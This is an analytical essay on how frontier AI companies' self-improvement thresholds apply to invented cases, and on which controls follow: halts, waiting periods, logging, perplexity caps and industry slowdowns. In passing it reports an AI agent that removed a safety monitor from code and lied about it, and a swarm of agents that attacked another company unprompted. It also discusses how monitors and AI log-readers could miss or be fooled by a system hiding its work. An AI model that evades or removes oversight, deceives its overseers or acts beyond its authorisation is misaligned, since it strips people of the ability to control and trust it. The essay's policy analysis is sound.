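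### Five companies each go half as fast again

Five leading companies each use AI to reach a pace of 1.5. The field makes 18 months of progress in 12, and no company reaches a doubling. Suppose that half of any company's progress comes from its own research and half from other companies' ideas, so that

pace = 0.5 × own research + 0.5 × pace of the others.

A sixth company uses no AI in its research but still speeds up by a quarter. Its own research runs at 1 and the others run at 1.5, so its pace is 0.5 + 0.75, or 1.25.

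The same formula applies to the other five. For a total of 1.5, each company's own research must also run at 1.5. If only one company had automated and the rest had stayed at 1, its pace would have been 1.25. Half of each company's speed-up therefore comes from its competitors' use of AI. To reach a pace of 2 with its competitors still at 1, a company would have to run its own research three times as fast as normal.

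Anthropic's threshold is clearly not met. The phrase "AI aggregate capabilities" doesn't specify whose capabilities, so it could mean those of one company's models or of the best models in the industry. In practice people have read it as the company's own. For example, the speed-up of 1.9 that The Indian Express reports comes from the scores of Anthropic's models. Both readings give the same result here because both paces are 1.5. But if the five companies' pace were 2.1, the sixth's would be 1.55, and on the industry-wide reading the sixth might have crossed the threshold without using any AI in its research.

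Spillover also makes it unclear which pace has to double. Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", but it doesn't specify whose AI or whose research. If one of the five companies takes this to mean that nobody uses AI for research, its normal pace is 1 and the threshold is 2. If it takes this to mean only that it doesn't use AI itself, its normal pace is 1.25, because it would still be getting ideas from its competitors at 1.5, and the threshold rises to 2.5. Under this second reading, the threshold becomes harder for any one company to cross as the whole industry automates.

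OpenAI's Critical level is clearly not met at a pace of 1.5. Whether High is met is unclear, because that depends on how much help the researchers get, and a company's pace is a poor measure of that when half the speed-up comes from outside the company. Each of the five companies might separately reach High and have to adopt stricter security, but OpenAI has no threshold for the 18 months of progress they make together.

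It is also unclear whether this case meets Google's threshold, but for a different reason. People at all five companies have used AI to accelerate AI development, and progress is faster whether "AI progress" means a company's or the field's. The only open question is whether a factor of 1.5 counts as "substantially" faster. Because Google gives no number and doesn't specify whose progress counts, its acceleration threshold is the only one of the four that could cover an industry speeding up together. For the same reasons, a company that didn't want to cross the threshold could easily argue that it hadn't.

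There is a good argument for not counting a speed-up of this size. The industry's speed-up in 2024, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, would have crossed an industry-wide threshold of 1.5 that applied regardless of cause, and developers might have learned to ignore the threshold. But smaller accelerations add up, and after four years at 1.5 times the normal pace, the field would be two years ahead of what anyone expecting normal progress had prepared for.

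### A customer speeds up and the developer does not

A developer releases a model that is very good at small experiments. One customer, a 40-person company that builds its own AI models, uses it to do two thirds of its research work ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, the company's research as a whole becomes 2.5 times as fast. The developer's own researchers spend nearly all their time on large experiments that the model can't design, so it speeds up only a twentieth of their work and the developer's overall pace hardly changes.

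This case clearly doesn't meet OpenAI's High level, because that level depends on the help "every OpenAI researcher" gets, and here the developer's researchers get very little. It clearly doesn't meet Critical either, since 2.5 is well short of 5.

That could change if the customer kept up a fivefold pace for several months. The words "causing a generational model improvement" do not exclude a customer's models, and OpenAI describes its thresholds elsewhere as covering what a system might "help someone do". The developer could then have released a Critical model even though its own research had barely changed. OpenAI's wording ties the effect to one model, which was awkward for the company with three models but helps here because the threshold applies wherever people use the model. Whether the model met the threshold would still be debatable, because a small company that repeats steps the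 leaders have already taken can move faster than the leaders did.

This case clearly does not meet Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic begins with a general description of AI that can "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. It doesn't say whose teams, but forty people are not a large team, and a customer far behind the leaders doesn't change the rate of progress of either the developer or the industry. If the customer were a leading developer, its progress would help set the pace of the field and might count under the industry-wide reading of "AI aggregate capabilities".

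It is unclear whether this case meets Google's threshold. The case fits the words "Has been used to accelerate AI development", because they do not specify who used the model. But the threshold also requires "AI progress" to have accelerated substantially, and one small company's progress may not be enough.

The table leaves out the thresholds that no model in these cases can meet.

| Invented case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
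|---|---|---|---|
| One agent retrains itself; the company's pace stays at 1 | High undecided: "impact" may mean actual or possible help. Critical not met: one skill, one weekend | Not met: aggregate capabilities barely change | Not met: progress has not accelerated |
| Thousands of agents raise one company's pace to 2.2 | High undecided: three models share the effect. Critical not met: less than fivefold | Met: more than double, because of automation, and still rising | Met: progress is substantially faster |
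| Five companies each run at 1.5 | High undecided: pace doesn't show how much the model helps. Critical not met: less than fivefold | Not met: neither a company nor the field has doubled its pace | Undecided: no number for "substantially" |
| A customer's pace rises to 2.5; the developer's hardly changes | High not met: the developer's researchers gain little. Critical not met: less than fivefold | Not met: neither the developer nor the field speeds up | Undecided: "AI progress" may or may not include the customer's |

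### "We can only measure ourselves"

A developer could defend these gaps by saying that it can answer only for its own models and measure only its own research. Anthropic makes a similar argument about safeguards. It says the overall danger depends on several developers, so if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

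This is strong as an argument about responsibility in the case of the five companies. If one of them stopped using AI for research, the other four would still run at more than 1.4 under the formula above. No single company could return the field to its normal pace, so it would be odd to hold one responsible for all 18 months.

It is weaker as an argument about measurement. Each of the five can see a pace of 1.5 in its own records, which is also the pace of the field. Anthropic and OpenAI chose higher numbers and Google chose none, so no threshold clearly applies, and better data about competitors would not change that. The sixth company does have a measurement problem, because it sees only 1.25 and might attribute the improvement to its own good work.

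None of the six can tell from its own records whether the others have also sped up, and published scores leave out unreleased models. *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged other developers to publish figures like its own on how much research AI does, using a public method so that people could compare laboratories. Those figures would show how much of each company's research AI does, but not how much faster its models are improving.

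OpenAI has suggested measuring capability instead. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company wants common benchmarks based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If every developer reported it the same way, outsiders could see whether five companies were all improving at 1.5 times the old rate. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values. So companies are right that they can't measure the field well for now.

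The companies do, however, expect to assess their competitors when their own obligations depend on it. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to make such judgements. But if a company hopes to know enough about its competitors to decide whether to pause, it could also roughly estimate how fast the field is moving.

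The customer's case is different, because the model belongs to the developer. A developer that answers only for its own models therefore has a reason to take an interest in what the customer does with this one. Measurement is again the harder part, since the developer can see how heavily the customer uses the model but not the customer's test scores or unreleased models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now monitors its frontier models in most external settings for mistakes and unsafe behaviour. But a thousand requests to fix training code would contain nothing unsafe, so a monitor could pass them all while the customer's pace more than doubled.

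### Google's argument from its own effort

Google gives a more specific reason for looking at its own research. For most dangers, it allows for the possibility that outsiders will get more out of a model than its testers do, since a terrorist group might spend months on a task that a tester tried for a week. Google sees AI research as an exception because it thinks nobody else is likely to work much harder at it than Google does. If a model could greatly speed up anyone's AI research, Google should therefore be among the first to notice the effect in its own work.

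This is a sensible answer to the worry that a customer might overtake the developer. Suppose the customer in the invented case used to make a tenth as much progress each year as the developer. At 2.5 times its old pace, it makes a quarter as much as the developer, so it is still falling further behind. A developer that monitors only itself will probably see the most advanced AI first.

But the argument assumes that the group putting in the most effort also gains the most from the model, and the invented customer is a counterexample. Its 40 researchers sped up by 150%, while the developer's much larger staff sped up by about 5%, because the model happened to suit the customer's work. At this threshold, Google recommends stronger security partly because access to such a model could help a threat actor "progress to yet more powerful models". That depends on how much the outsider gains, and the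 developer's gain could be a serious underestimate of that.

Google's argument is even less useful in the five-company case, because the field can reach 1.5 without any of the five trying harder than Google. Google would see the acceleration in its own records if it were one of the five, but as the sixth company it could employ as many researchers as anyone else and still see only 1.25. Its own pace is a good guide to the field's only if it automates its research about as much as its competitors do. Google gives no figures, for itself or for others, to support its expectation about effort, so an outsider cannot check whether it does.

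## Which controls follow from each picture

When a company crosses a threshold, people who fear a single system that improves itself want a way to stop that system, while people who fear the automation of research want to slow or monitor the research, at one company or across the industry. Developers tried or proposed both kinds of control in 2026, but most would do little if the other picture were right.

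### Halting one model

At the Critical level for self-improvement, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This suits the fear of a runaway system because it stops work on one particular model. The best guide to what such a halt would involve is the framework's cybersecurity category, which has the same rule at its Critical level.

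OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also set up automatic monitors for every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the reasoning the model writes as it works and trigger a security response if an action looks dangerous.

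OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, and limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

In practice the rule worked as a checkpoint. It delayed OpenAI somewhat and led to tighter security, but OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were adequate and when it had them. The short stop doesn't prove that the safeguards were poor, since a well-prepared company might need only a few weeks. But the safeguards did not settle whether OpenAI could trust Astra with its own code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about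 it.

A halt on self-improvement would have to restrict the developer's own staff, because the developer itself is using the model. A developer can reduce the danger of cyberattacks by making the released model refuse certain requests, but such filters for customers make no difference to self-improvement.

Even then, a halt would achieve little if the speed-up came from many models together. Researchers could move their work to the models still allowed, as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted Astra.

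### Making each new model wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a subject for global talks (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). This control would apply to the step from a model to its successor. Amodei argued in September that developers had to slow down because AI was advancing drastically faster, driven mainly by its growing ability to build the next generation. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

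On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made a speed limit one of five principles for legislation. He wants it to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, rather than the limited kind that Anthropic already practises. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as calling the full kind "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* defines it as building successors without human intervention and understanding. Including understanding matters because engineers might keep approving changes that they no longer understand.

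Under the proposed law, a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Anthropic "will adopt, as an experiment," a short waiting period. The waiting period was therefore still a plan when the essay appeared, although Freedom Bunker described it as a rule already in force.

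The wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and this wording also exempts ordinary work such as answering customers. Some work is harder to classify. For example, a tool that detects faulty training runs makes training both safer and faster, so someone at Anthropic would have to decide whether a new model may build it.

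Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, but it works more like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor. A rod lowers the reactor's k, whereas a waiting period postpones the gain from each model without reducing it. People can use the delay to study a new model before it influences the next one.

How much time they gain depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which researchers can go on using in the meantime. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days delays the successor by

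W × (1 − 1/s)

days, as long as the research would take at least W days with the old model. During the wait, the staff do W days of work at the old speed, which the new model would have helped them do in W/s days. The table shows the delay for three waiting periods.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
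| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period would barely slow gradual automation, in which each model helps a little more than the last, but it would do far more against a sudden jump. If only the newest model could do the research, a 90-day wait would limit the loop to about four model generations a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26.

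Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the level of ability he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 90 days could add 540 days, about a year and a half, but only if each model were vastly better than the last. At 1.5 times the old speed, they would add 180 days. Häggström has trouble putting into words how inadequate he finds the 14 days. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also criticises the longer wait, and Common Dreams (2026) quotes his view that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

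The Straits Times reports Amodei's response to the objection that the waiting period is too short. He says that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. This delays the whole training run, while the waiting period only keeps researchers from using one of their tools. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

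In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that if the company with the best model wants everyone to slow down, it should make sure its own staff can't use that model for frontier research (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard opposes slowing down and would rather give more people access to the technology, but his test is fair for companies that do want a slowdown. Anthropic's waiting period would meet it for two weeks per model.

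The waiting period covers less if the danger is one system changing itself. An agent that rewrites its scaffold creates no newly trained model, so the 14-day wait never starts. If an agent retrained its own weights, the wait would start only if the result advanced the frontier and somebody noticed. After the 14 days, the waiting period places no limit on what the model can do to itself.

### Watching one company

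Anthropic's threshold for automated research leads mainly to records, tests and reports. The company announced in November that it had met the threshold, and since then it has been due to reach what its policy calls an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic describes this as keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from Claude's public constitution, which sets out how the model should behave.

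These logs could help with either picture, because they would record both an agent tampering with its successor's training data and the ordinary work of thousands of agents. But the searches Anthropic lists are for misconduct, so they would miss a speed-up from many approved uses of AI. Anthropic could detect that speed-up by also using the logs to measure how much sooner staff finished each job.

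If a system hides what it is doing, the AI that reads the logs is the weak point, especially if it is a copy of the model it monitors. Anthropic addresses a similar danger in its policy, recommending to the industry that by the time AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, developers should consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

Logging doesn't slow anything down either. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 rewrite removed the company's implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic instead promised to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap, though it says these goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic therefore publishes more once the threshold is crossed, but it still decides how fast to proceed.

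Williams and Freund say Anthropic is to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports assess the overall danger from its models, including some unreleased ones, and explain why the company went ahead with them. They suit a gradual acceleration, because readers can compare one report with the next. But if progress runs at twice the normal pace, a six-month gap between reports covers what would normally be a year of progress, and a sudden jump could start and finish within that gap.

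Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. METR's finding that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration supports this objection. Mowshowitz doubts that a legal requirement would help much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he worries that a company could easily game a compulsory report, and points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for California's law that is separate from the policy it uses for its real decisions.

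Amodei proposes requiring every company to host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. With access like an employee's, they could check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and would be well placed to notice research speeding up. But Mowshowitz says the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

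Detecting a problem also doesn't guarantee the power to stop it. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei's proposed law would let the government or licensed testers block a release, but a system can improve itself long before anyone releases it. His proposed risk assessment before each frontier training run would address this danger more directly, though it would still miss changes that don't require such a run.

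### Limits for every developer

Calls for the whole industry to slow down came before Amodei's essays. In June Anthropic suggested a global way to slow or pause AI, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American reports that Anthropic wanted the leading laboratories to take part and to be able to show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, and Amodei's September essay links to it.

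In that essay, he proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a possible system of checkpoints, in which a model that reached a certain ability level could not advance further until its developer showed evidence of specific safety properties. Amodei says governments may have to grant antitrust exemptions, because competitors who agree to slow down together could otherwise look like a cartel.

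Some of Anthropic's commitments already depend on its competitors. It promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. According to Williams and Freund, its earlier policy started with strict protections and had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax them if a competitor moved ahead without any. Anthropic now starts with weaker protections, they write, and strengthens them if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

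Whether limits are in place from the start matters most when companies know little about each other. Suppose two developers would each accept strict limits if the other did. Under the old approach, both keep the limits until one sees the other break them. The new approach starts them both without limits, and they stay that way until one can show that it has adopted them. This is hard to change without a law or an evaluator that both trust.

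Williams and Freund still prefer the new version on balance, because a company that is unlikely to keep a promise to pause has a reason to deny that it has reached a threshold. Anthropic's announcement in November fits this argument, since by then the company could admit that it had met the threshold without implying a pause. But METR had published its own findings five days earlier, so Anthropic might have made the announcement under the old policy too. Williams and Freund also welcome a promise to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. This promise could spread a better filter or monitor through the industry, but it is less likely to spread a slowdown, which costs the leading company more than almost any other safeguard.

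Google's framework likewise warns that some measures are much less valuable unless the whole field adopts them. Protection against theft is the clearest example, because a thief who can't steal Google's model can look for a developer whose model is a few months behind and easier to steal.

All these conditional measures assume that developers move at roughly similar speeds. If one system could take off within weeks, its developer would waste the only time available by waiting for proof that its competitors were also being careful.

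OpenAI's proposal does not depend on whose research produced a model. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes common limits based on how well models predict text. A model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p(i) is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next at position i, its average loss over N tokens is

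L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better predictions.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's loss figures on its main test set, which comes from the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

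Under his proposal, developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI backed the idea in a statement on 30 November, saying that the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor the models, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. The company also complained that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether others follow similar standards. It said its own pause in training in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

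Pachocki's argument for a limit starts from research automation. He thinks that AI could produce a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that AI's help with safety research is unlikely to keep up. But he attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

A shared limit would work if five companies each progressed 50% faster. All of them would have to stop at the same score, and none would have to prove what caused its progress. But the limit does not slow a company down until the company reaches it. If AI self-improvement became a runaway process, a developer could go from well below the limit to reaching it within one generation, which would leave people less time to build the monitoring tools they needed.

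The limit is much weaker against a system that improves itself after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, despite being almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. An agent that rewrote its scaffold or improved through reinforcement learning could likewise become far more capable without coming any closer to the limit. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to catch this kind of improvement.

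According to The Vanguard USA, besides the difficulty of comparing laboratories, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not map directly onto particular tasks and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. He also says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. Whoever chose the first limit would therefore be guessing which abilities would appear just past it.

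Comparing models' losses is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose that two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 760. If the first divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the second into 900, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.84. A rule that forbids losses below 0.80 would then permit only the second model. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but a company would still look more advanced than it was if its training data happened to resemble the test.

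There is some evidence that companies could use a common test. HeadTopics reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, supported the proposal and published a score of 0.819 for a Microsoft model on OpenAI's dataset. That is close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals such as Anthropic and the developers of open models would also accept a cap.

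### Incumbents, rivals and a full stop

Some critics think that controls like these would mostly protect the companies proposing them. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could afford to comply, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to shut AI down. The objection that controls protect large companies is stronger for audits and embedded evaluators than for the waiting period. Anthropic's version of the waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a smaller company that is catching up would not have to wait. Anthropic's policy also says that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But if small companies were exempt, the controls would not cover customers like the 40-person company whose research a larger developer's model speeds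 up by 150%.

Others say that slowing down is pointless if rivals carry on. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A law that applied to all American companies would hardly change their order. A delay of 81 days per generation, as in the last row of the table, could use up an eight-month lead over China in three generations. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because they would then slow down too.

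Amodei proposes to slow China by other means. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on exports of advanced chips, better protection against theft, and measures to stop competitors from training on American models' answers without permission. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Critics on the other side say slowing down is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Common Dreams also quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who say nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerously with official endorsement. Charlie Bullock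 of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

Amodei says he will make passing such laws one of his top priorities, but he rejects a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. Amodei's first argument would not apply to such a pause, so he would have to justify continued development solely by its benefits and his confidence in safety.
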